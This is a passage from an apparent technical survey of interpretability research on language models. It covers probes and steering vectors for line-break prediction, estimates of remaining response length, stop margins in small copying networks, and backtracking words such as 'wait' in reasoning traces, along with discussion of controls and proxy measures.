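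In a linear type of network, he fitted one direction that changes the number of copies when added to the state. Adding it produced exactly the intended output in 91.1 to 97.4% of cases, depending on the trained model. Adding the average difference between the states for different instructions did so in 54.7 to 72.4%. He also tested random directions of the same length as the fitted one, a kind of control that the Gemma study lacks. These almost never worked (at most 0.1%), although the networks still copied at least 95% of the symbols correctly. The effect on stopping therefore depended on the particular direction, not on the size of the disturbance.

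These networks have only 128 hidden units and perform a single artificial task, so their mechanism may have no counterpart in Gemma. The control is easier to apply to Gemma. It would involve setting five randomly chosen active features to zero, at the same positions in the same SAE, and counting the items in the new lists.

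## Line breaks and response length: internal estimates of what remains

The logit difference, the letter probability and the stop probability all come from the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. Activations earlier in the network can also contain information about text that doesn't exist yet, such as how much room is left on a line or how many tokens remain in a response. A probe trained to read such a quantity estimates it at every position from a single forward pass. Researchers then need to check the estimates against finished text and test whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

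### Where to break a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model trained on them learns to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The task is harder for a language model than for a person because the model receives tokens with no indication of how many characters they contain.

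In one of their prompts, the earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with "element with atomic number 13, also called". Adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the correct next token is a line break. If the element is number 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. With a width of $k$, $c$ characters used and a next word of length $\ell$ (including its space), the rule is to break the line when

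$$\ell > k - c$$

To test Haiku systematically, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

A linear probe on an early layer predicted the number of characters used with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The average activations for the counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisted curve rather than lying along one direction, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. Ten features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, each respond to a different stretch of this curve.

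Gurnee and colleagues first tried one-dimensional probes and patching, and made little progress. They didn't know to separate line width from the number of characters used, or that the width appears only at line-break tokens. The features led them to the right variables. A probe can only find what its labels define, so poorly chosen labels can waste a lot of work even when the model has a clear mechanism.

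### Comparing the remaining space with the next word

An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing a vector for the current token with a vector for the earlier one, and draws mainly on the tokens with high scores. Some heads in Haiku, which the researchers call boundary heads, use this mechanism to compare the number of characters so far in the current line with the width of the previous line. Their weights rotate the curve for one quantity relative to the curve for the other, so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break only when the current line is nearly full. In a 2026 archival version of the paper, Gurnee and colleagues report a highest cosine similarity between the two sets of probe directions of about 0.25 before this rotation and about 1 after it.

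A single boundary head cannot measure the remaining space. For example, one head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Several heads with different offsets together distinguish all the values in the relevant range.

Near the end of the network, the characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions. If we plot one against the other, the words that don't fit all lie on one side of a diagonal line, so a linear boundary can separate "break" from "continue". On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, which is the chance that a random position with a break scores higher than a random position without one. Part of the error comes from Haiku's prediction of the next word. The researchers also think the final decision involves more than this boundary, for instance when a word spans several tokens.

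### Interventions on the count

The first test removed the subspace that holds the character count from one early layer. This greatly increased the model's loss where the next token was a line break but had little effect elsewhere. The baseline removed random subspaces of the same size. General damage to the model would have raised the loss on other tokens too, so this is good evidence that line breaking in particular depends on the subspace.

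In a finer test, the researchers changed the model's internal character count for the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. They did this in three early layers, at the last two tokens. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break. Substituting values for the number of characters remaining also altered the prediction.

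A third test changed the text instead of the activations. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, where a line count might sensibly restart. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length shifted these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the line break prediction, which originally had a probability of 0.79. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. The line break remained the top prediction with most of them, and the few that disrupted it substantially were mostly code delimiters. The disruption correlated with how much a string diverted the counting heads' attention.

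All three tests measure what the model predicts at given positions in a fixed text. A single token determines whether the line breaks at each position, so the probability of a line break measures the behaviour directly, and only the internal count needs validation as a proxy. The tests don't cover documents the model writes itself, where one early break could change the apparent line width for all later lines.

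### Why a known answer helps

The correct place to break a line can be calculated, so a program can label every token in a large corpus with the line width, the characters used and the characters remaining. Researchers can then compare each step in the proposed mechanism with a true value. They can also change one variable, such as the length of the next word, and predict how the output should change.

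In the Gemma 2 list study, "a short list" has no correct length, so there is no true number of items remaining after the third vegetable, and a list of 12 items after an ablation is unusual but not wrong. A probe for the items remaining would need labels from sampled lists, and a second sample from the same prompt would give different labels. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently and that researchers can easily label. Line breaking meets both conditions better than ending a list does, but the correct break still depends on the next word. If the source text breaks a line before "aluminum", a model about to write the shorter word "tin" would be right to continue the line.

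Because the line width is known, the error can also be measured in characters. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B by calculating $c + \ell - k$ at its first predicted line break, which is negative if the break comes too early. The average error was 13.5 characters. They also found a similar helix-like curve for the character count. Removing the three directions that contain this curve sharply increased the error at every width they tested, while removing three random directions had no effect.

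The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of the model. They trained one on correct line breaks and the other only to bring its internal count closer to an ideal helix, with no feedback on its output.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Fit to the ideal helix ($R^2$) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

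Both kinds of training helped, but the version with the tidiest helix was not the most accurate. When Todd and colleagues copied the helix coordinates from either fine-tuned version into the original, the error fell only to 12.9 characters. Copying other subspaces or later layers recovered much more of the improvement. The model needs its count to break lines well, but the clarity of that count poorly predicts how well it breaks them. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a less formal comparison, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

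A similar mechanism appears in tasks that require counting tokens. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a fixed length that end in a specified word. They found a subcircuit that compares the current position with the goal length to estimate how much remains, with the same geometry as in the line-break study. The model also uses this subcircuit in some tasks where it must infer the goal length from context.

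### Remaining length without a goal

Most responses have no prescribed length. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, asked whether activations still allow a prediction of how many tokens remain. For a response of $T$ tokens, including EOS, their target after token $t$ is

$$r_t = T - t$$

Anyone can calculate $r_t$ from a finished response, but it has no fixed value during generation because $T$ depends on tokens the decoder has yet to draw. Its expected value can be calculated from the later stop probabilities in the same way as the expected list length, counting tokens instead of items.

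The researchers trained two linear probes on activations from all layers. The Completion Length Probe uses activations at the last token of the prompt to predict $T$. The Remaining Count Probe uses activations at each token of the response to predict $r_t$. They compared the second probe with two baselines. The exact countdown starts from the first probe's prediction and subtracts one per token, so it uses no activations after the prompt. The constant median predicts the same number at every position, chosen to minimise the average absolute error.

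They used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B) and seven datasets. In the two synthetic datasets, the model counts up to a number or down from it. The other five are GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions that need reasoning), OpenThoughts-1k (problems with long solutions) and TriviaQA (short factual questions). The researchers sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7 with a limit of 1,024 tokens and discarded every response that reached the limit. The table gives the average absolute errors for Llama, in tokens.

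| Dataset | Constant median | Exact countdown | Remaining Count Probe | Test responses discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 | 0% |
| Count down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 0% |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 | 0.5% |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 | 16.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 | 14.0% |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 | 31.0% |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 | not recorded |

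The Remaining Count Probe beat the constant in all 20 combinations of model and dataset tested. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 combinations and lost to it by more than a token in 5. Activations during the response clearly add information to the initial estimate on GSM8K, but on MMLU-Pro they add nothing that a linear probe can use.

An average error of 37 tokens is large for responses that average about 227 tokens. It might be good enough to help a server schedule requests, but it is much too coarse to predict which token will end a response.

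### How much the prompt's wording explains

A long question about several people probably needs a long answer, and a probe could detect this without the model having any estimate of its own. Merzouk and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to surface features of the GSM8K prompts (their length and the words they contain). Its average error in predicting Llama's response length was 50.5 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always predicting the median and 42.3 for the Completion Length Probe. Surface features account for about half of the probe's advantage over the median.

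They also trained probes on shuffled targets, including one version that kept each response's counts of remaining tokens but assigned them to the wrong positions. Its error was 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the normal probe in the same run. The normal probe's accuracy therefore depends on tracking progress through a response, since knowing the response's length alone would not have been enough.

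The surface regression uses only the prompt, so it tests only the first probe. An equivalent test for the second probe would use simple features of the response so far, such as the number of equations written or whether a phrase like "the answer is" has appeared, but the study doesn't include one. In a separate check on Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, a probe that used only the token embeddings did much worse than one that used all layers. This rules out the current token as the sole source of the estimate, but not simple cues in the preceding text.

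### Ten responses to the same prompt

The activations at the end of a prompt are the same every time the model runs, but the length of the response is not. No prompt-only predictor can follow that variation. If $g(x)$ is any prediction from the prompt $x$, its average absolute error has a lower limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|T - g(x)| \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,|T - \operatorname{median}(T \mid x)|$$

Merzouk and colleagues estimated this limit by having Llama answer each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions ten times. A response's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. Using the median of all ten lowered this to 30.0, because each response then helps set the median it is compared with. The true limit lies between these values. The probe's error of 42.3 tokens is 1.22 to 1.41 times the limit, so most of that error comes from sampling and no better probe could remove it.

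The prompt-only probe therefore estimates the centre of the distribution of possible response lengths, not the length of any particular response. Because it was trained with squared error, its estimate is closer to the mean than to the median. Suppose a prompt leads to a 100-token response half the time and a 300-token response the other half. The best prediction under squared error is 200 tokens, a length that never occurs. A researcher who compared this prediction with one sampled response would find an error of 100 tokens and might wrongly conclude that the activations contain no information about length.

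The limit also depends on the decoding settings, and it is zero under greedy decoding. A probe that reads the response as it is generated can do better than the prompt-only limit, because the tokens already sampled remove some of the variation.

### Uneven transfer between datasets

A probe that captures a general representation of remaining length should work on datasets other than the one it was trained on. Merzouk and colleagues counted a transfer as successful if the probe beat always predicting the new dataset's median. Probes trained on natural-language datasets transferred successfully in 29 of 44 cases. Those trained on the two counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28, both when a probe trained on counting up was tested on counting down.

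The researchers suggest that a single feature of the prompt determines the length in the counting tasks, so a probe can succeed there by using a direction unrelated to length elsewhere. When the model counts down, a probe could also estimate how much is left from the number just written, but when it counts up, that number rises as the remainder falls. For Llama, the probe trained on counting down had an error of 4.1 tokens on its own task and 183.8 on counting up, much worse than the constant's 117.8. Reading the current number would explain both results, though the study doesn't test this.

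A probe can beat the constant on a new task and still be much less accurate than a probe trained on that task. On counting up, Llama's OpenThoughts probe beat the constant with an error of 100.4 tokens, but a probe trained on the task had an error of only 35.1. Transfer from GSM8K was also inconsistent, and Llama's GSM8K probe beat the constant on only one of four other datasets. These results fit a mixture of general and dataset-specific cues better than one shared length signal.

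### The jump at "Wait"

Unlike the two baselines, the Remaining Count Probe can give a higher estimate as the response continues. Merzouk and colleagues examined what happens at "Wait", a word with which models often begin to question their own work. Llama never wrote it in its GSM8K test responses, so they used Qwen3-4B, which wrote it 55 times across 45 of 1,287 responses.

At the "Wait" tokens, the estimate rose by 72.8 on average. It fell by an average of 0.7 at control tokens from other responses, which were matched by position and by the probe's overall error. The estimate rose at 95% of the "Wait" tokens and 48% of the controls. Of the 7,938 different tokens in the responses, "Wait" had the largest average increase.

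A rise in the estimated number of remaining tokens isn't necessarily an error, although the true number in any one response always falls by one per token. Suppose a response has a 90% chance of ending in 10 tokens and a 10% chance of starting again with "Wait" and continuing for 300. The expected remainder is 39 tokens. If the decoder then draws "Wait", the expected remainder rises to about 300.

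The researchers note that their controls match position but not token identity. In the training data, "Wait" usually comes before a long remainder, so the probe may have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever that word appears. The same jump would then occur even if the model wrote "Wait" and finished in the next sentence. Comparing instances of "Wait" that precede short and long continuations would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could also sample many continuations from just before and just after the word and check whether their average length also differs by about 73 tokens.

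All 55 instances came from responses on which the probe was less accurate than usual. In the researchers' detailed example, the estimate rises from 71 to 277 when 802 tokens remain. The direction of the change may be informative, but the new estimate is still far too low. It is also unclear whether such words are a good measure of revision.

### Steering by the probe's direction

To test whether the probe's direction can influence the length of real responses, Merzouk and colleagues used it as a steering vector in Llama on all the GSM8K test questions. At layer 24, the average response length ranged from 155 tokens at a strength of −8 to 283 at +8, compared with 227 without steering. Every intermediate strength also changed the length in the expected direction. At most 2.1% of responses in this range of strengths reached the token limit, and the unsteered model still assigned the text fairly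 high probability.

Other layers gave less orderly results. At layer 8, a strength of +4 made responses shorter, and at layer 16 the same strength made 67.1% of them reach the length limit. The researchers chose layer 24 and its range of strengths after seeing these results, which makes the smooth relationship look somewhat more reliable than it is. They didn't measure whether the shortened solutions were still correct.

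Unlike Dräger in his experiments on recurrent networks, they also had no random-direction control. Adding a large enough vector in any direction may change how long a model writes. Positive and negative strengths had opposite effects at layer 24, which makes pure disruption less likely but doesn't show that the probe's direction is special. Even with a successful control, steering would show only that changing activity along the direction affects length. The researchers note that only patching or removing the direction's natural activity could show that the model uses it in ordinary generation.

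### What the discarded responses leave out

When a response reaches the token limit, $T$ is unknown. Treating it as 1,024 would teach the probe to underestimate, so discarding the response is a reasonable choice. But the quantity that the probe learns is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,T - t \mid \text{text so far},\; T \le 1024\,]$$

and this can be far below the expected remainder over all responses. If 70% of responses average 400 tokens and the other 30% reach the limit, the overall average is at least 587 tokens, but a probe trained on the finished ones would predict about 400.

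The filter also makes late positions artificially easy to predict. In the remaining data, at most 124 tokens can follow token 900. If a token's position in the response can be decoded from the activations, the probe can use this limit. The same prediction on an unfiltered response could be wrong by thousands of tokens. The filter also reduces the error of the constant median, so we can't tell from the published figures whether it makes the probe look better or worse relative to that baseline.

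The filter removed less than 0.5% of Llama's responses on GSM8K, so its effect there is negligible. On OpenThoughts-1k it removed 31% of the test responses and 37.5% of the training responses, so those results apply only to problems that the model could finish in about 1,000 tokens. The "Wait" experiment kept 1,287 responses to 1,319 questions, so the filter presumably removed 32. These may include some of the longest retractions, since a response that repeatedly revises its answer is more likely to run out of tokens.

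The discarded responses matter most when a study is about failures to stop. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, this filter would have removed the responses that revealed the damage from pruning.

An unfinished response still contains usable data, because none of its first 1,024 tokens was EOS. Estimating a stop probability at each position, as for lists, would use those tokens. A study can also calculate the median of $T$, though not the mean, as long as fewer than half of the responses reach the limit. At a minimum, it can report the share of unfinished responses beside its errors, as Merzouk and colleagues do for most of the Llama datasets. They couldn't do so for Olmo and Mistral because they hadn't kept the necessary records.

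### The EOS margin

The small copying networks that Dräger trained allow a more direct measurement. In symbols, the EOS margin is

$$m_t = z_{t,\text{EOS}} - \max_{v\ne\text{EOS}} z_{t,v}$$

where $z_{t,v}$ is the score of token $v$ at step $t$. A network that always outputs its highest-scoring token stops at exactly the first step where $m_t$ is positive. The margin requires no training or labels and has no estimation error.

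Under random sampling, the margin alone doesn't determine the stop probability. At temperature 1 with a margin of zero, EOS has a probability of 50% if it ties with one other token but only 9% if it ties with ten, assuming the remaining tokens have negligible probability. The probability of EOS is therefore the better measure for sampled text.

To find out how the instruction controls the margin, Dräger ran a network on the same sequence with two different copy counts, $J$ and $K$, and subtracted one hidden state from the other:

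$$\Delta_t = h_t^J - h_t^K$$

Both runs store the same sequence, so $\Delta_t$ isolates the effect of the count. The scores are linear in the hidden state, so the instruction changes the difference between the EOS score and the score of token $v$ by $(w_{\text{EOS}} - w_v)\cdot\Delta_t$, where $w_v$ holds the output weights for token $v$. This formula applies at every step, including those where the network is far from stopping.

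In the linear networks, the hidden state consists of 64 two-dimensional planes, and the difference rotates at a constant speed within each one. Each plane raises or lowers the EOS margin depending on the angle of the difference in that plane. These contributions largely cancel during copying, but near the intended end they add together and the margin becomes positive.

Dräger tested this by turning each hand through a different random angle without changing its length. The networks then stopped at the intended step in only 1.5 to 4.7% of runs, but still copied at least 99.9% of the symbols correctly. When Dräger turned all the hands through the same angle, they stayed aligned and 26.8 to 31.6% of runs stopped correctly. Alignment is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the hands' direction relative to the output weights also matters.

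The hidden states of the nonlinear networks instead depend mainly on how many steps are left, almost regardless of the original instruction. A network with two copies left is in nearly the same state whether it began with three or four. After subtracting the average effect of the current symbol, Dräger could predict the number of remaining steps from two dimensions with an $R^2$ of 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the network.

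This readout is the closest counterpart to the Remaining Count Probe, but it comes from a much easier setting. The networks are deterministic, so each state has one true remaining count, with no spread between samples. Dräger could also shift a state to one with one fewer copy left and check that the network stopped early. But all his sequences had eight symbols, so he couldn't tell whether a network tracks the total steps remaining or tracks the copies and the position within a copy separately.

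The margin is exact for the next token, but a margin of −5 can occur one step before the end or a hundred steps before it. The probe estimates that distance, but its errors in Llama are tens of tokens, and there is no proof that the model relies on the same information. Researchers could connect the two by removing the natural activity along the probe's direction while Llama generates new responses, and recording the probability of EOS at each step. If the model uses the estimate, the stop probabilities should change more than when researchers remove activity of similar strength along a random direction.

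## Backtracking in reasoning models: words, probabilities and full traces

The jump that Merzouk and colleagues found at "Wait" matters most if the word marks a real change in the reasoning. In the reasoning trace they write before an answer, reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they abandon or recheck a line of reasoning. No simple rule can reliably identify backtracking.

Researchers measure it in three ways. A person or a judge model can read each sentence and label it. A program can count words such as "wait". The third measure is the probability that such a word comes next at a chosen position:

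$$p_{\text{bt}}(t) = \sum_{v\in\mathcal{B}} p(v \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is a list of backtracking words, each a single token. This probability is closely related to the count, because each position adds its own probability of a listed word to the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of listed words}] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde p_{\text{bt}}(t)\Big]$$

The average on the right is over sampled traces, and $\tilde p_{\text{bt}}$ is the probability under the decoding settings in use, so it is exact for the word itself. It becomes a proxy when a researcher treats the word as a sign of backtracking, or uses one position to draw conclusions about the whole trace.

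### Keywords compared with a judge and with people

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested the first of these assumptions. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for reasoning. They generated 300 traces from prompts in ten categories and had GPT-4o label the sentences that backtrack. To score their steering experiments, they used a cheaper measure, the fraction of the $N$ words in a trace that are on a short list:

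$$b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[w_i\in\{\text{wait, hmm}\}\big]$$

The word list varies within the paper. The formula includes "wait" and "hmm", a later vocabulary analysis uses "wait" and "but", and the comparison with the judge searches only for "wait".

That comparison treats GPT-4o's labels as correct. Precision is the share of sentences containing the keyword that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and recall is the share of labelled sentences that contain the keyword. The last column shows precision divided by recall, which is the ratio of labelled sentences to sentences containing the keyword.

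| Steering strength | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Labelled sentences per keyword sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 64.9% | 64.1% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 62.5% | 66.7% | 64.5% | 0.94 |
| 8 | 48.1% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 0.71 |
| 12 | 47.7% | 62.9% | 54.2% | 0.76 |

Without steering, the keyword misses about a third of the labelled sentences and flags a similar number of others, so the two totals almost agree. With steering, these errors no longer cancel out. If keyword sentences became ten times as common between steering strengths 0 and 8, labelled sentences would become only about seven times as common. The keyword still detects a large increase but overstates it.

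GPT-4o also mislabels some sentences. When Ward and colleagues read the sentences containing the keyword, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking, including some that GPT-4o had put in other categories, such as "uncertainty-estimation". The keyword's precision may therefore be better than the table suggests. But the 83% covers only sentences that contain the keyword, so it doesn't measure backtracking expressed in other words. It is also a single figure for all the sentences they read, whereas the keyword's agreement with GPT-4o got worse under strong steering. Ward and colleagues consider both measures reasonable for their purposes but recommend better ones where precision is critical.

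### Steering models with and without reasoning training

Ward and colleagues computed their steering vector by taking the average activation shortly before a backtracking sentence and subtracting the overall average. Positions 8 to 13 tokens before the sentence worked best, and these usually fell at the start of the previous sentence. They computed one vector from the reasoning model's activations and another from the original Llama's activations on the same traces. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

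Steering with either vector made the reasoning model write many more backtracking words but did not have this effect on the original Llama. The researchers conclude that reasoning training repurposed a direction the original model already had. The result for the original Llama is hard to interpret because $b$ is based on keywords. A model without reasoning training may rarely write "wait" or "hmm", so if steering made it change course in other words, $b$ would stay near zero. Labels from a judge would show whether it changed course.

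Ward and colleagues multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix to test whether it directly raises the logit of "wait". The vector from the original model's layer 10, where steering worked best, had no significant positive effect on the keywords' logits. Vectors from late layers did raise them, but steered less well. This rules out a direct boost to the word, but later layers could still turn the vector into a "wait" that has little effect on the reasoning that follows.

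The vector also outperformed five alternatives, including random noise, the model's average activation and vectors for other kinds of reasoning step. However, noise alone noticeably increased the share of "wait", which shows why steering experiments need a random control. The researchers' informal impression was that the text stayed coherent under noise, so perhaps disturbing the computation leads the model to do real rechecking.

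The direction performed poorly as a probe because it was active at many positions where the model did not backtrack and inactive at some where it did. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that trigger backtracking.

### One word list or another

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used a broader list of 13 phrases, including "actually", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake". They used synthetic games, in which a player must discover a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, to find a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents how likely the current approach is to succeed. The direction is the average activation after the text that satisfies the rule, minus the average before it.

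They then generated ten traces for each of 455 questions from the AIME mathematics competition and marked a trace as backtracking if it contained any of the phrases. By this measure, 1,584 of the 4,550 traces backtracked (35%). Activations along the value direction were lower in the backtracking traces and dropped just before the phrase appeared. Steering towards high value reduced the share of traces with a phrase, and steering towards low value increased it. Steering also changed how often the model answered "yes" when asked whether its solution would be correct.

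Scoring a whole trace as yes or no gives the same result for one "actually" as for twenty changes of method. The word can also appear in a plain statement, such as "this is actually a square". Longer traces also have more chances to contain a backtracking phrase. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 60% of the traces that reached 5,500 tokens contained one. Their main comparison allows for this by matching positions in the trace, but the steering result compares whole traces. If phrases occur at random, on average once every 2,000 tokens, 63% of 2,000-token traces contain at least one, compared with 39% of 1,000-token traces, so a steering vector that only halved the length would appear to suppress backtracking.

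*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) uses yet another list and measures it at only one kind of position.

| Study | Backtracking words | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | wait, hmm | Share of all words in the trace |
| Jiang and colleagues | 13 phrases, including wait, actually, hold on | Whether the trace contains any of them |
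| Cheng and colleagues | wait, but, however, hmm, alternatively, maybe, another | The next token after a proposed answer |

A trace that switches methods with "Alternatively" counts as backtracking only under the third list, and one that corrects itself with "Actually" counts only under the second. The percentages from the three studies are therefore not comparable.

### What follows a proposed answer

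Cheng and colleagues studied answer proposals, which are sentences that reach an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop. For example, "Therefore, I think the answer is 10" is a proposal, but "Maybe the answer is 10" is not. A proposal is final if no other proposal follows it in the reasoning, and mid-trace otherwise.

The traces came from three open models with 32 billion parameters each: Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen 3 32B and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (Distill for short). The questions came from three mathematics datasets (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA-500) and two multiple-choice ones (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro). Four traces were sampled per question at a temperature of 0.6, and the more than 9,000 that reached an answer were kept.

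A judge model found the proposals. On 60 traces that the researchers labelled by hand, it had 91% precision and 79% recall for mathematics, and 87% precision and 91% recall for multiple choice. All 60 traces came from Olmo, and the researchers also used them to refine the judge's prompt, so it may be less accurate on other traces. The researchers then checked by hand that the judge had not missed the last proposal in each trace.

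The table shows how often one of the seven words came directly after a proposal.

| Model | Mid-trace proposals | Mid-trace, GSM8K only | Final proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | 60.6% | 40.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen | 52.2% | 37.8% | 0.9% |
| Distill | 61.8% | 39.6% | 1.9% |

This contrast supports using $p_{\text{bt}}$ as a proxy. When a backtracking word appears, the model is almost certain to continue. When none appears, that is much weaker evidence that the model will stop, because mid-trace proposals are so common. Olmo's traces contain about nine mid-trace proposals for every final one, and roughly 40% of those nine are followed by a word that isn't a backtracking word. As a result, about 79% of all Olmo's proposals without a backtracking word are mid-trace. On GSM8K, which has easier questions, most mid-trace proposals have no backtracking word after them.

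### Confidence and commitment directions

Cheng and colleagues suspected that a model stops once some internal measure of confidence is high enough. To find one, they added a sentence after each proposal, "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is", and calculated the expected digit:

$$\text{VC} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\; p(d)$$

The researchers read this verbalised confidence from a single token after an opening they wrote, as with the prefilled answers to multiple-choice questions. Within traces, it correlated only modestly with stopping, with a rank correlation of 0.22. The maximum possible was 0.57 because stopping is a yes-or-no variable.

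The confidence direction is the average activation at proposals with above-median confidence minus the average at those below the median. The commitment direction is the average activation at final proposals minus the average at mid-trace proposals. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 around the layers where confidence steering worked best.

In the first test, the researchers added or subtracted a direction at only the last token of each of 500 held-out proposals and recorded the effect on $p_{\text{bt}}$. In a separate test, they steered the last token of the confidence sentence and recorded the change in VC. The table gives the distance between the effects of negative and positive steering. It also includes a third direction, which separates proposals with high $p_{\text{bt}}$ from those with low $p_{\text{bt}}$.

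| Direction | Range of $p_{\text{bt}}$, in points (Olmo / Qwen / Distill) | Range of VC (Olmo / Qwen / Distill) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 58.5 / 64.5 / 74.4 | 4.7 / 4.3 / 6.1 |
| Commitment | 55.6 / 64.1 / 81.4 | 1.1 / 1.2 / 0.6 |
| Word probability | 78.6 / 95.4 / 94.5 | 0.4 / 0.7 / 1.1 |

The confidence direction changed the backtracking word about as much as the commitment direction did, although the researchers had derived it from a different question at a different position. The commitment direction barely changed stated confidence. Part of this difference comes from the scale, since a proposal that scores 8 can rise by only one point. But even for proposals with low initial confidence, the commitment direction changed stated confidence by less than a point on average.

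The word-probability direction, used as a control, had the strongest effect on the word but little effect on confidence, so the confidence direction can't simply be a direction for "wait". Confidence also tends to rise through a trace, so the confidence direction might encode position. When the researchers matched the high and low groups by position, the resulting direction kept 89% of the effect on $p_{\text{bt}}$.

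$p_{\text{bt}}$ may not measure stopping equally well in every model. For Olmo and Qwen, activity along the confidence direction correlated with both $p_{\text{bt}}$ (−0.68 and −0.60) and whether a proposal was final (0.49 and 0.64). For Distill, it correlated with $p_{\text{bt}}$ (−0.46) but not with whether a proposal was final (0.00). A study of Distill that relied on $p_{\text{bt}}$ alone would have found a link to backtracking but missed that the link doesn't extend to whether a proposal was final.

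### Fewer backtracking words, but few early endings

The proxy and the behaviour diverged more clearly when Cheng and colleagues compared steering with editing the text. They selected mid-trace proposals after which the model had written a backtracking word. At each proposal, they either steered the last token towards confidence or appended a confident sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is X". They then measured $p_{\text{bt}}$ and the share of continuations in which the reasoning ended within 128 tokens. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

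| Model | Steering: $p_{\text{bt}}$ | Steering: early endings | Confident sentence: $p_{\text{bt}}$ | Confident sentence: early endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | −47.9 | +10.5 | −2.7 | +15.9 |
| Qwen | −70.3 | +15.6 | −13.9 | +27.3 |
| Distill | −70.8 | +26.2 | −31.0 | +44.2 |

In all three models, steering reduced $p_{\text{bt}}$ far more than the added sentence did, but it was far less effective at ending the reasoning. Steering cut Olmo's $p_{\text{bt}}$ from about 86% to 38%, but early endings rose only from 3.5% to 14%. Many continuations must have started with some other word and carried on reasoning.

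The confident wording of the added sentence accounted for only part of its effect. A neutral "So the answer is X" produced an increase in endings 39% to 67% as large, perhaps because models often repeat an answer just before they stop.

### Steering the rest of the trace

Next, the researchers steered every token after a proposal until the model finished. They sampled four continuations per proposal and compared each with an unsteered continuation from the same point. The table shows the results for the confidence direction at each model's best positive and negative strengths. Strengths are in multiples of the typical activation size. Changes in proposals and length cover mid-trace proposals only, while changes in accuracy cover all proposals.

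| Model | Strength | Further proposals | Length in tokens | Accuracy in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | +0.75 | −6.2 | −1,906 | −0.6 |
| Olmo | −0.25 | +6.0 | +3,472 | +0.2 |
| Qwen | +0.25 | −2.0 | −618 | −0.6 |
| Qwen | −0.25 | +4.9 | +2,183 | −0.7 |
| Distill | +0.5 | −4.4 | −1,446 | 0.0 |
| Distill | −0.1 | +3.3 | +1,877 | −1.2 |

Averaged over the models, positive steering removed 4.18 proposals and 1,323 tokens, and negative steering added 4.75 proposals and 2,511 tokens. These counts are much better evidence than the change in $p_{\text{bt}}$ because they come from finished text and don't depend on a list of words.

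The judge that counts proposals could still introduce a bias. Its instructions exclude hedged sentences, and Cheng and colleagues observed that steering changes how confidently the model words a proposal. More confident wording should make more sentences qualify, but positive steering reduced the count, so this bias would make the measured effect too small.

Most of the accuracy changes in the table are no larger than noise, since resampling without any steering changed accuracy by −1.1, +0.8 and −0.5 points in the three models. But the loss is small partly because the researchers picked the best steering strengths from a sweep over these same proposals and required accuracy to stay close to its original value.

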